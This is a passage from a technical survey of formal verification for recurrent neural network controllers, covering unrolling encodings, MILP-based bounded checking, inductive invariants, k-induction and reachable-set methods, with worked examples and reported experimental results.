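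Verifying unrolled networks in closed loop is no easier. In slides on their 2019 method, Akintunde and colleagues state that checking a recurrent controller and its plant against a requirement with a fixed horizon is coNP-complete. This means that a short counterexample can show that the requirement fails, but there may be no short proof that it holds. A solver may therefore finish early by finding a violation if the requirement is false, but it has to exclude every case if the requirement is true.

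These results concern the worst case, and some problems, such as the memory cell, are far easier. But they explain why the horizon matters so much. Doubling the horizon doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of combinations. A plain network with 16 hidden units has about 65,000 combinations over one step and about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ over eight.

### Input on Start and Input on Demand

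A feed-forward network takes all its inputs in the first layer, but an unrolled network needs the input for step 4 only in the fourth copy. The network therefore has to carry later inputs through the earlier layers. Akintunde and colleagues define two ways of doing this and prove that both give the same output as the original recurrent network.

With Input on Start, the first layer multiplies every input in the sequence by the input weights $W_x$. Later layers carry each result forward unchanged until its time step, when the network adds it to $W_h h_{t-1}$. With Input on Demand, the layers carry the raw inputs forward instead, and each layer multiplies only the input it is about to use by $W_x$.

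Input on Start and Input on Demand give the same result but need different numbers of nodes. For a network with two inputs and three hidden units, unrolled for four steps, Input on Start uses three nodes for each waiting input, one per hidden unit. The four layers have 12, 9, 6 and 3 nodes, a total of 30. Input on Demand uses two nodes for each waiting input, so the layers have 9, 7, 5 and 3 nodes, a total of 24. The difference grows as the hidden state becomes larger relative to the input.

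The nodes that carry waiting values must not apply a ReLU, because it would replace negative numbers with zero. In the earlier four-step run of the memory cell, a ReLU would change the input −1 at step 3 to 0, and the output would be 2 instead of 1.

### The verification algorithm

Unrolling the network alone is not enough in a closed loop, because each observation depends on the previous action. The algorithm of Akintunde and colleagues therefore builds one MILP problem from the initial states, the plant, the sensors and the unrolled network. It first collects the constraints on the initial states, then selects one of two procedures depending on the form of the requirement.

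For $X^k C$, which requires $C$ to hold after $k$ steps, the procedure is as follows.

- Lines 3 and 4 start a loop over the time steps.
- Line 5 gives the current state its own name, $x_n$, so that later steps do not overwrite it, and adds the constraints that link it to the observation $o_n$.
- Line 6 adds an unrolled network that computes the action $a_n$ from the observations $o_0, \dots, o_n$, and then the constraints that give the next state. Line 7 ends the loop.
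- Line 8 adds the negation of $C$ for the final state and calls the solver. If the problem has no solution, the algorithm returns "true".

For $C_1\,U^{\le k}\,C_2$, which requires $C_2$ within $k$ steps and $C_1$ until then, the algorithm has to call the solver at every step.

- Lines 9 and 10 start the loop, and line 11 adds the negation of $C_2$. Only runs that have not yet reached $C_2$ remain.
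- Lines 12 to 14 return "true" if no such run exists.
- Lines 15 to 17 return "false" if one of the remaining runs violates $C_1$.
- Lines 18 to 20 extend the remaining runs by one step, in the same way as lines 5 to 7.
- Line 21 returns "false" if the loop ends with some run still short of $C_2$.

The printed loop has the same limits in both procedures, but by the paper's definitions the first needs $k$ extensions and the second needs $k+1$ checks, so one loop is off by one. This is easy to correct in an implementation.

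The second procedure checks the earlier tank requirement, $(s \le 100)\,U^{\le 2}\,(s \le 90)$ for initial levels up to 100, as follows. At step 0, the algorithm keeps the levels above 90 and finds none above 100. After one step with the valve open, these levels are at most 95. Some are still above 90, so the loop continues. After a second step with the valve open, the level is at most 90, so no run remains and the algorithm returns "true".

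### The pendulum experiment

Akintunde and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called RNSVerify, which passes the MILP problem to the commercial solver Gurobi. They tested it on the recurrent pendulum controller described earlier. They had trained this controller with Q-learning, in which the network estimates the long-term value of each possible action. The network has two outputs, one for a push of −1 and one for +1, and the controller applies the push with the higher estimated value.

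The initial angle $\theta$ lay between 0 and $\pi/64$ (about 2.8 degrees to the right), and the angular velocity between 0 and 0.3. They tried every horizon from one to eight steps with four tolerances for leaning to the left, $\pi/10$, $\pi/30$, $\pi/50$ and $\pi/70$, for 32 combinations per unrolling. The solver ran on a machine with a laptop processor and 4 GB of memory. The table gives the number of variables in each problem and the solving times for the widest tolerance, $\pi/10$ (18 degrees).

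| Steps | Input on Start, time | Input on Demand, time | Input on Start, variables | Input on Demand, variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 s | 0.004 s | 273 | 273 |
| 2 | 0.052 s | 0.060 s | 736 | 620 |
| 3 | 0.372 s | 0.247 s | 1,455 | 1,055 |
| 4 | 2.578 s | 2.176 s | 2,494 | 1,590 |
| 5 | 20.57 s | 10.04 s | 3,917 | 2,237 |
| 6 | 73.97 s | 13.99 s | 5,788 | 3,008 |
| 7 | 54.30 s | 31.93 s | 8,171 | 3,915 |
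| 8 | 693.2 s | 0.689 s | 11,130 | 4,970 |

Input on Demand performed better in 25 of the 32 combinations, was slower in five and tied in two, although the paper states that it performs better in all cases. The seven exceptions are all at three steps or fewer, and the largest difference is 0.3 seconds, so they do not change the overall result.

Input on Demand was about 1,000 times faster at eight steps but only 1.7 times faster at seven, and the number of variables at eight steps differs by a factor of only 2.2. It also took far less time for eight steps than for seven, although the problem was larger. The most likely explanation is that the requirement fails at eight steps and the solver found a violation early. The narrower tolerances show similar drops. With $\pi/30$, for example, the time fell from 5.359 seconds at four steps to 0.293 seconds at five. If this explanation is right, the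 factor of 1,000 is a poor measure of the speedup for proofs, and the ratios at five to seven steps, between 1.7 and 5.3, are a better guide.

The paper describes one violation in detail, which occurs at three steps with a tolerance of $\pi/70$. According to the slides, the tool found several faults in the controller. A violation at one tolerance is also a violation at every narrower tolerance for the same number of steps, since a pendulum that leans past the wider limit is also past the narrower one.

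Sources also disagree on how well the method scales. The paper calls the performance promising and says it scales well with the number of steps, whereas the slides note that it degrades as the runs get longer. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points to scalability problems in the results and lists two further limits, that the horizon is fixed and that the plant must be describable by linear constraints. The variable counts support the more cautious view, since they grow with the cube of the number of steps in both unrollings. At 20 steps, the same pattern would give about 115,000 variables for Input on Start and 34,000 for Input on Demand.

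### Avoiding repeated copies

Much of this growth is avoidable, because the algorithm adds a new unrolled network at every step and each one recomputes the hidden states from the beginning. Over eight steps, the pendulum controller's problem contains 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the 16 hidden units. Eight copies would be enough if each step reused the previous hidden state.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) builds the problem this way, extending the encoding in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023). Each step adds one set of variables for the plant and the hidden state, so the size of the encoding grows linearly with the number of steps. The encoding is exact for recurrent networks with ReLU activations. It allows the plant several possible next states, so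 an engineer can describe the tank's unknown inflow directly. It also accepts requirements joined with "and".

Before calling the MILP solver, the method computes rough bounds on every quantity, step by step. It uses them to replace each ReLU whose input cannot change sign. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a small recurrent network that has two inputs between 0 and 1:

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1 - y_2 + z_{t-1}), \qquad z_0 = 0$$

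The requirement is that $z$ stay at or below 2. The rough bounds treat $y_1$ and $y_2$ as independent, so they allow $z$ to rise by 1 at every step. These bounds prove the requirement for two steps but not for three. They also show that $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so $y_2$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ and needs no binary variable. Solving the exact problem that remains shows that $y_1 - y_2$ is never positive, so $z$ stays at 0.

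Hosseini and colleagues report that their method was faster than the previous best in every test on single-agent and multi-agent control tasks, by up to a factor of ten. This speedup is useful, but it may allow only a few more steps when running time grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the pendulum experiment, the Input on Demand times for the widest tolerance rose by a factor of about 3.4 per step between three and seven steps. At that rate, a solver ten times as fast could handle about two more steps in the same time.

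### Curved activation functions

All of these encodings rely on the two straight pieces of a ReLU, which sigmoid units lack. An earlier study, *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, 2015), examined a sigmoid controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller was a feed-forward network with two hidden layers, and its inputs were the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The network had no memory, so it did not itself need unrolling. The study used bounded model checking, which copies the whole closed loop once per time step and uses a solver to search for a run that breaks the requirement.

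The solver, iSAT3, accepts exponentials, sines and cosines. It keeps an interval for each unknown and narrows them until one is empty or the box they form is very small. For example, if $h = x + y$, with $h$ between 1 and 9, $x$ between 1 and 3 and $y$ between 4 and 10, then $h$ must be at least 5 and $y$ at most 8. If the solver cannot narrow a box further, it returns the box as a candidate, which may not contain a solution.

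The cart's physics caused as much difficulty as the network. Each control step lasted 20 milliseconds, and a numerical approximation of the cart's motion divided it into ten smaller steps, which became more than 400 constraints for the solver. Computing which states the system can reach from a given starting range took 2 seconds for one control step, 95 for two and 660 for three. Four steps exceeded the limit of 900 seconds, and ten exceeded the memory limit of 8,000 megabytes. Checking whether the system can reach a particular set of states was harder, and already failed at three steps.

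Scheibler and colleagues identify two causes. The solver discarded small improvements to the intervals to avoid endless narrowing, which left the intervals too wide. It also processed the hundreds of intermediate quantities in a poor order, so it had to recompute many of them. They therefore added dedicated functions to the solver that compute the network's action and the next state in one piece. Checking the simple question over 500 steps (ten seconds of simulated time) then took 75 seconds, though the solver needed 1,024-bit numbers to control rounding errors. For the harder question, they report results only up to ten steps (a fifth of a second) and conclude that the method still handles only short horizons and very basic safety properties.

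General-purpose solvers still had difficulty with curved functions eight years later. *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina, 2023) compared four SMT solvers on networks for predictive maintenance, which estimates when a machine will need repair. The networks were feed-forward and fully connected, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations, and were trained on data from 185 hours of sensor recordings of an electric motor on a test bench. The requirement covered a single prediction, with no plant or sequence of decisions. It was a robustness property: a small change to the sensor readings must not change any output by more than a set amount.

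Guidotti and colleagues deliberately used off-the-shelf solvers without encodings tailored to neural networks. They found that the solvers could verify networks with sigmoid or tanh activations only to a limited extent. An unrolled LSTM poses a harder problem of the same kind. Each unit applies three sigmoids and two tanh functions per step, so 16 units over eight steps involve 640 sigmoid and tanh evaluations and 384 products of two variables.

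## Proving safety beyond a fixed number of steps with invariants

A controller may run for hours, but unrolling checks only a fixed number of time steps. A proof for an unlimited horizon must rule out a violation after any number of steps. No algorithm can do this for every recurrent network, but such proofs exist for many individual networks. They usually rely on an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Invariants can also greatly reduce the computation needed to check long fixed horizons.

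### Why no algorithm settles every case

Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every plain recurrent network with ReLU memory, whether some input string makes its sigmoid output at least one half. The theorem assumes rational weights and exact arithmetic. The inputs are letters from a finite alphabet, each encoded as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

The proof makes a network imitate a probabilistic automaton. This is a machine with finitely many states that moves between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter it reads. Bollig first rearranges the automaton so that only one letter leads into each state. Each memory unit then holds the probability of being in one state:

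$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(P h_{t-1} + C x_t - 1)$$

The matrix $P$ contains the automaton's probabilities. The term $C x_t$ is 1 for units that belong to the current letter, which cancels the $-1$. It is 0 for all other units, so their sums cannot be positive and the ReLU sets them to 0. The network's output is at least one half exactly when the automaton accepts the string with probability at or above a chosen threshold. No algorithm can decide for every automaton whether such a string exists, so no algorithm can decide for every network whether some input makes the output at least one half.

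Bollig also cites Siegelmann and Sontag's older result that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer with unlimited memory. A network has a fixed number of units, so it needs numbers of unlimited precision to store unlimited memory, but real hardware rounds numbers to a limited precision. A network with 16 hidden units of 32 bits each has at most $2^{512}$ hidden states. A program could in principle check them all, but there are far too many to do so in practice.

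Reachability in a closed loop can be undecidable even when the network has no memory, because the plant carries information from one step to the next. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, proved this for feed-forward ReLU controllers when the plant has several possible next states. Hosseini and colleagues proved a similar result for systems with recurrent controllers and requirements in full linear temporal logic.

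These theorems rule out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every system, but it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. In Bollig's setting, a program that tries longer and longer strings eventually finds a violation if one exists, but otherwise runs forever. Proving safety therefore requires an argument that covers all string lengths at once.

### Replacing the memory with a bound

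Jacoby and colleagues use invariants to avoid unrolling. They build a feed-forward network, which they call a snapshot network, that describes a single step of a run.

1. Each memory cell becomes an ordinary input, connected with the same weights as before.
2. The time step $t$ becomes one more input, which the solver treats as a real number between 1 and the horizon.
3. An invariant limits the memory inputs, usually by an amount that depends on $t$.
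4. The limits on the original inputs and the forbidden outputs stay the same, but now apply to this one step.

The snapshot network has one more node than the original network, regardless of the number of time steps. Unrolling a network with 16 memory units for 100 steps would add 1,584 nodes.

For the memory cell, let $m$ be the memory at the beginning of step $t$, so that the output is $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(m + x)$. The invariant is

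$$m \le 3(t-1)$$

In the base case, $t = 1$ and the memory is 0, so the invariant holds. For the inductive step, suppose the memory at step $t$ is at most $3(t-1)$. The input is at most 3, so the output is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$. This output becomes the memory at step $t+1$, where the invariant's upper bound is also $3t$. To check the inductive step, a solver searches the snapshot network for an output above $3t$ and finds none.

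Once the invariant is proven, the solver can use it to check the requirement that the output stay below 16 for five steps. Because the time $t$ is at most 5, the memory is at most 12 and the output at most 15. The snapshot formula is therefore unsatisfiable, which proves the requirement without any copies of the cell.

This reasoning is sound because the invariant allows every memory value that a run can produce, but it may also allow others. Suppose an engineer replaces the invariant with $m \le 15$, which holds throughout a run of five steps. The solver can then return a counterexample with a memory of 15 and an input of 1, which gives an output of 16. This counterexample is spurious because the memory reaches 15 only after five inputs of 3, so the output of 16 would come at step 6, beyond the horizon.

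The bound $m \le 15$ also fails the inductive step, because a memory of 15 and an input of 3 give 18. A bound can therefore hold for every run considered without being inductive.

### One bound for every horizon

The invariant $m \le 3(t-1)$ holds at every step, but it grows with time and cannot prove a fixed limit forever. In this case no proof exists, because the cell really does exceed any limit if enough inputs of 3 arrive. Suppose instead that the cell keeps only half of its memory at each step:

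$$v_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,v_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad v_0 = 0, \qquad -3 \le x_t \le 3$$

The condition $0 \le v \le 6$ is now an inductive invariant. It holds at the start, where $v_0 = 0$. If it holds before a step, the sum is at most $0.5 \times 6 + 3 = 6$ and the ReLU prevents a negative result, so the condition also holds after the step. The output therefore stays at or below 6 for any number of steps. To check the inductive step, the solver only has to show that no combination of a memory value between 0 and 6 and an input between −3 and 3 gives an output above 6. This query contains one ReLU and does not take time as an input.

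No constant bound smaller than 6 holds, because repeated inputs of 3 produce the outputs 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on, which approach 6. For example, a bound of 5.9 fails the inductive step, since $0.5 \times 5.9 + 3 = 5.95$, and it is also false, because the sixth output is about 5.906.

This works because the factor of 0.5 is less than 1. For any factor $w$ between 0 and 1, the same argument gives a bound of $3/(1-w)$, which is 30 when $w$ is 0.9. When $w$ is 1, the old memory never fades, so no constant bound exists. Lyapunov functions from control theory extend this idea to systems with many interacting quantities.

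### Searching for an invariant

In a trained network, nobody knows the right invariant in advance, and the general problem of finding one is undecidable. Jacoby and colleagues therefore fix its form and search for the numbers. Their template limits each memory cell by two lines that start at zero:

$$\alpha_l\,(t-1) \le m \le \alpha_u\,(t-1)$$

For a single cell, the method finds the upper slope $\alpha_u$ by repeatedly halving a range. It increases the slope if the inductive step fails, because the bound is too tight, and decreases it if the inductive step succeeds but the requirement does not follow, because the bound is too loose. For the original memory cell, with a limit of 16 over five steps, the search starts with a range from −100 to 100.

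| Slope | Inductive step | Largest output allowed at step 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fails | | increase the slope |
| 50 | holds | 203 | decrease |
| 25 | holds | 103 | decrease |
| 12.5 | holds | 53 | decrease |
| 6.25 | holds | 28 | decrease |
| 3.125 | holds | 15.5 | requirement proven |

Any slope of at least 3 but less than 3.25 would work. If the range becomes very small without a proof, the method stops. In that case, either the requirement is false or proving it requires a different kind of invariant.

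The second case can arise with the cell that keeps half of its memory. Its first output can be 3, so the slope must be at least 3, and the template cannot express the constant bound of 6. A slope of 3 is enough to prove that the output stays below 7 for three steps. At the fourth step, the template allows an output of $0.5 \times 9 + 3 = 7.5$, so the proof fails, even though the output always stays below 7.

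When a network has several memory layers with one cell each, the method works through them in order and uses the bounds from earlier layers to prove the next. In an example from the paper's appendix, a second cell adds up the outputs of the first. Its output must stay below 60 for five steps, and it never exceeds $3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45$. Jacoby and colleagues give $9(t-1)$ as the invariant for the second memory. This bound is true, but it fails their own inductive check. At step 4, it allows a memory of 27, and the first cell can add 12, which gives 39 and exceeds the next step's bound of 36. The smallest slope that passes is 12, but this allows an output of $48 + 15 = 63$ at step 5, which is too loose to prove the requirement. A linear bound fits poorly here because the sum grows with the square of time.

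Memory cells in the same layer are harder to handle because their bounds depend on each other. Suppose one cell computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_1 + m_2 - x)$. If $m_2$ stays at 0, a slope of 3 is enough for $m_1$. If $m_2$ can also grow by 3 per step, both memories can be 3 at step 2, and the first cell's output can then be 9, above its bound of 6. Loosening the bound on one cell can therefore invalidate the proof for another.

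Jacoby and colleagues use a MILP solver to choose all the slopes in a layer together, minimizing the gaps between upper and lower bounds. If the resulting invariant is too weak, they run the solver again with extra constraints that tighten every bound by a small amount. The MILP problem includes constraints for every time step, so the method still depends somewhat on the horizon. But the problem covers only one layer at a time, and solving it was never the slowest part of their experiments. They also describe a search that takes less computation and changes one slope at a time, but it tends to need more attempts.

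### The speaker-recognition experiments

Jacoby and colleagues tested their tool, RnnVerify, on six networks that identify a speaker from a voice sample. The requirement was a robustness property, and there was no plant to control. Each network had about 220 neurons, with 40 inputs, 20 possible speakers and ReLU activations. Most of each network was feed-forward, with only two to eight memory units in one or two layers.

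The experiments used 25 random input vectors per network, each repeated for 2 to 20 time steps, for a total of 2,850 queries across all networks. An adversary could change every number in the input by up to 0.01 at each step. The solver had to show that the speaker with the second-highest score could not overtake the one with the highest score at the last step. A proof therefore does not rule out a third speaker overtaking both.

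The tool terminated on every query, taking a median of 5.39 seconds and at most 5,701. It proved 1,919 queries, or 67 per cent. The other 931 are unresolved, because the linear invariants were too weak to prove them and the tool does not establish that the violations it finds are real. The results depend strongly on the number and arrangement of the memory units.

| Memory units | Proven, all horizons (of 475) | Proven at 20 steps (of 25) | Mean time at 20 steps |
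|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 475 | 25 | 8.6 s |
| 2, then 2 | 475 | 25 | 15.2 s |
| 4 | 336 | 12 | 264.4 s |
| 4, then 2 | 329 | 15 | 24.3 s |
| 4, then 4 | 240 | 8 | 8.2 s |
| 8 | 64 | 2 | 71.3 s |

With eight units in one layer, the tool proved all 25 queries at two steps, five at three steps and only two at each longer horizon. It did far better on the network with two layers of four units, which has the same number of memory cells. This is consistent with the difficulty of handling cells in the same layer, although six networks are too few to establish the cause. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the losses at longer horizons to bounds that keep growing while the real values usually do not, as in the cell that keeps half of its memory. They attribute the few cases where the number of proofs rose with the horizon to numerical instability in the solvers.

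In a separate comparison on a smaller network, RnnVerify solved a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, had not finished after 24 hours. All of these proofs still have a fixed horizon, because every query sets an upper limit on $t$. The running time for a long horizon also depends on the underlying verifier, Marabou, whose checks of candidate invariants took 85 per cent of the total.

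### Invariants for a controller and its plant

In a closed loop, the invariant has to cover the plant and the hidden state together. The water tank with the noisy sensor is a useful example. Its controller remembers $u$, the highest level that the readings so far allow, and opens the valve when $u$ exceeds 90. Separate limits on the level $s$ and the memory $u$ are not enough, because they would still allow a full tank together with a memory of 40. The following invariant relates the two:

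$$s \le u \quad \text{and} \quad s \le 100$$

The invariant holds at the start if the level is at most 100, because the first reading plus 5 is at least the true level $s$. At each later step, the controller adds the largest possible inflow to $u$ and subtracts the same outflow as the plant, so $u$ remains at least as high as $s$. The new reading can lower $u$, but never below $s$.

Because $u$ is never below $s$, the controller opens the valve whenever the level exceeds 90. As shown earlier, this rule keeps the level at or below 100, so the tank does not overflow in any number of steps as long as the sensor error stays within 5.

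Hosseini and Lomuscio present what they believe is the first sound algorithm for verifying a closed loop with a recurrent controller over an unlimited number of steps. It applies to ReLU networks and to plants described by linear constraints. The algorithm assumes that the plant has stayed in a safe set $C$ so far and computes every action the network could take after any such history. It then checks whether each action keeps the plant in $C$ for one more step. If so, the plant stays in $C$ forever.

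As written, the check combines every state in $C$ with every possible action. For the tank, it would combine a level of 100 with a shut valve, because the network shuts the valve at lower levels. The next level could then be 110, and the check would fail even though the controller is safe. The algorithm then returns "false", which means only that it found no proof.

Their three-page paper contains no experiments. Hosseini and colleagues later reimplemented the 2023 method for fixed horizons and tested it on a simulated lunar lander. The controller had two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the requirement limited the lander's angle after a given number of steps. For ten steps, the 2023 method took 1,392 to 2,241 seconds, and the new method took 396 to 553. RNSVerify needed about 8,000 seconds or more for five steps and exceeded the 10,000-second limit for six. From four steps on, the new method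 was 1.3 to 4 times as fast as the 2023 method in this test, well short of the factor of ten mentioned earlier.

For an unlimited number of steps, Hosseini and colleagues search for an invariant from two directions. The minimal search starts with the initial states and adds those reachable after one step, two steps and so on. It succeeds when a step adds nothing new. The maximal search starts with every conceivable state and applies the update repeatedly until all remaining states meet the requirement. The maximal set does not cover the first steps, so the algorithm also checks the states the system can actually reach during them.

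The two searches can differ, as in the cell that keeps half of its memory. The minimal search never finishes, because the largest output keeps rising towards 6 without reaching it. Suppose the output must stay at or below 7. The maximal search starts with all values from 0 to 100, and the upper end falls to 53, 29.5, 17.75 and eventually about 6.73 after seven steps, which proves the requirement. If the limit were exactly 6, the maximal search would not finish either, although the invariant $0 \le v \le 6$ proves the requirement immediately.

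Hosseini and colleagues applied both searches to a cart that balances a pole, using a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. The recurrent controllers received the cart's position and the pole's angle but no velocities, so they had to rely on memory. At every step, the cart had to be within 1 unit of the centre and the pole's angle had to be at or below a limit between 4.5 and 18 degrees. The printed formula for this requirement restricts the angle in one direction only.

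A controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units met the requirement for every limit, and each check took less than 12 seconds. A controller with one layer of 16 units failed for every limit, in less than three seconds each. For a controller with one layer of 32 units, the tool found an invariant for the narrowest limit, 4.5 degrees, in 41 seconds, but timed out after 10,000 seconds for the limits of 6 and 18 degrees. A pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 6 or 18, so the first proof, if correct, also covers the wider limits. The paper does not explain why the minimal search, which does not depend on the limit, succeeded only once.

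Some requirements state that something must eventually happen, such as a pendulum reaching the upright position. An invariant can disprove such a requirement by showing that the system never reaches the required state. Hosseini and colleagues also search for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without having met the requirement and can therefore repeat the loop forever. For a recurrent controller, both the plant and the hidden state must return to their earlier values. In the original memory cell, an input of 0 at every step keeps the output at 0, which disproves the requirement that the output eventually exceed 1.

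### k-induction

Ordinary induction assumes that a condition holds at one step and proves it for the next. With $k$-induction, the verifier assumes that the condition holds for $k$ steps in a row before proving it for the next one. The base case then has to cover the first $k$ steps. Suppose a cell uses its output from two steps earlier:

$$v_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,v_{t-2} + x_t), \qquad v_{-1} = v_0 = 0, \qquad -3 \le x_t \le 3$$

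Assuming that the latest output was at most 6 is not enough to prove that the output never exceeds 6, because the one before it might have been 100, which would make the next output as large as 53. If the last two outputs were both at most 6, the next is at most $0.5 \times 6 + 3 = 6$. The first two outputs are at most 3, which completes the proof for $k = 2$. A larger $k$ can replace a more elaborate invariant, but the solver then has to handle $k$ copies of the system, which brings back the computational burden of unrolling.

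In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) used a form of $k$-induction to guide the training of a controller that steers one spacecraft towards another in two dimensions. The network was feed-forward, with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and took the spacecraft's position $(x, y)$ and velocity $(\dot{x}, \dot{y})$ as input.

They wanted to show that the spacecraft makes progress, but it sometimes has to brake before it can approach. The condition therefore allows two kinds of progress. From any state in the region, after some number of steps $k$, at least one of these inequalities has to hold:

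$$|x'| + |y'| < |x| + |y| - \varepsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad |\dot{x}'| + |\dot{y}'| < |\dot{x}| + |\dot{y}| - \varepsilon$$

The primes mark the values after $k$ steps, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The first inequality means that the spacecraft is closer, and the second means that it is slower. The spacecraft must move closer at some point, because otherwise its speed would keep falling by at least $\varepsilon$ every $k$ steps and eventually become negative, which is impossible.

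Mandal and colleagues first tried a controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification took a long time, and in many regions the solver found counterexamples for every $k$ they tested. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started less than a metre from its target, moved steadily away and turned back only after many steps. In response, they made the network smaller, replaced its tanh activations with ReLUs and rewarded the controller for reducing the same distance that appears in the condition. They also shortened the initial distance in training from 150 metres to 5.

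They then checked the new controller for positions up to 25 metres from the target and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second, both measured along each axis. They divided this region into 71 parts, and the solver proved the condition in all of them. The required $k$ ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Half of the parts took less than two seconds, but the slowest took more than an hour.

The result does not prove that the spacecraft docks. Mandal and colleagues note that this would require also proving that the spacecraft keeps getting closer once it is approaching, which they leave to future work. The argument also needs the condition to hold wherever the spacecraft goes, but the check covers only states within the chosen region. In separate work on the same docking problem, Mandal and colleagues proved both safety and arrival with certificates based on Lyapunov functions.

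Because this controller has no memory, position and velocity completely describe the starting state. With a recurrent controller, the solver would also have to consider every hidden state it cannot exclude, including some that no real history produces. Those states could make $k$-induction fail even though every real run makes progress.

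## Bounding the hidden state of ReLU, LSTM and GRU networks

To use an invariant, a verifier first has to find one. It can instead compute, step by step, which hidden states the network can reach. It starts with a set $R_0$ that contains the initial memory and a set $X_t$ of permitted inputs for each step, and computes sets that satisfy

$$R_t \supseteq \{\, f(h, x) : h \in R_{t-1},\; x \in X_t \,\}$$

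where $f$ is the update rule. These are reachable sets. The method is exact if the two sides are equal and over-approximates the network if $R_t$ is larger. If no memory in these sets leads to a forbidden output, the requirement holds up to the horizon. For the memory cell with inputs between −3 and 3, the sets are the intervals from 0 to 3, from 0 to 6 and so on, up to 15 at step 5.

Researchers have tested these methods mainly on networks that classify speech, text or images, and in one case on a simulated psychological task. None of these experiments involved a plant, although Zhang and Xu's method is designed for closed loops.

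### Intervals, polytopes and star sets

Suppose two memory units receive the same input $x$ between −3 and 3:

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 + x), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - x)$$

Neither sum is ever negative, so $p + q$ is always 6. Intervals store only a lower and an upper limit for each unit, here 0 and 6 for both. This takes very little computation but allows $p = q = 6$, which can never occur. If a unit at the next step computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 7)$, its true value is always 0, but the intervals give an upper limit of 5.

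A polytope is a region with flat faces, and it can express any linear relation between units, including $p + q = 6$. Software stores it as a list of inequalities, one per face, or as a list of corners. Applying the network's weights is easier with corners, and cutting the region in two is easier with inequalities, so a verifier often needs both. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that no known method converts either list into the other in polynomial time. Even a box has 14 faces and 128 corners in 7 dimensions, and 64 faces and more than four billion corners in 32 dimensions.

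Liang and colleagues therefore enclose each polytope in a larger one with fewer corners. They also estimate probabilities by random sampling, so the larger polytope must have the same dimension as the original. If the original were a line segment and the larger one a square, a random point in the square would have zero probability of landing on the segment.

Star sets describe the same regions differently. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, define a star by a centre $c$, vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and constraints on the coefficients:

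$$\{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; C\alpha \le d,\;\; l \le \alpha \le u \,\}$$

In the example, the centre is $(3, 3)$, the only vector is $(1, -1)$, and $\alpha$ is the input $x$. The verifier multiplies the centre and the vectors by the weights and leaves the constraints unchanged. It then adds the next input by appending that input's vectors and constraints, and neither step requires the corners.

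Other operations become harder with stars. Finding the exact range of one unit requires solving two linear programs. Invariant proofs must check whether one star contains another, and Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020) point out in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* that this check still requires converting both stars to polytopes.

A ReLU causes difficulty for polytopes and stars alike, because it bends any region that lies on both sides of zero. An exact method has to split the region and treat each piece separately. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two units and one input:

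$$s_1 = 0.1p + 0.2q + 0.2x - 0.2, \qquad s_2 = 0.3p - 0.4q - 0.1x + 0.5$$

The old memory $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.2, the old memory $q$ between 1.0 and 1.2, and $x$ between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.19 to 0.26 for $s_1$ and −0.05 to 0.26 for $s_2$, which would allow four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. But $s_2$ is negative only if $x$ is above 0.5, and $s_1$ is then at least 0.11. The two units are therefore never inactive together, and a solver that keeps the relation between $s_1$ and $s_2$ finds only three combinations.

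### How errors grow over time

Bounds on gates also become loose when a verifier does not track the dependence between two quantities. For example, $\sigma(a) + \sigma(-a) = 1$ for any $a$. If $a$ lies between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0.269 and 0.731, so interval arithmetic bounds the sum only between 0.538 and 1.462.

A GRU's new memory is a weighted average of its old memory and a candidate, with weights $z = \sigma(a)$ and $1 - z = \sigma(-a)$. If the old memory and the candidate both lie between −1 and 1, so does the new memory. Interval arithmetic loses this bound because it treats the two weights as independent. If $a$ lies between −1 and 1 at every step, the upper bound on the memory rises from 1 to 1.46 after one step, 1.80 after two and 2.05 after three, approaching a limit of about 2.72.

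In that example the error at least levels off. It can also grow without limit while the true values shrink. Take two units whose ReLUs stay active, and let $p$ and $q$ now be their deviations from a resting value:

$$p' = 0.6p - 0.6q, \qquad q' = 0.6p + 0.6q$$

Each step rotates the pair $(p, q)$ by 45 degrees and shortens it by about 15 per cent. If both deviations start between −1 and 1, they lie between −0.19 and 0.19 after ten steps. Interval bounds don't account for the rotation and grow by a factor of 1.2 at each step, so they reach ±6.2. Polytopes and stars represent the true region exactly because the step is linear.

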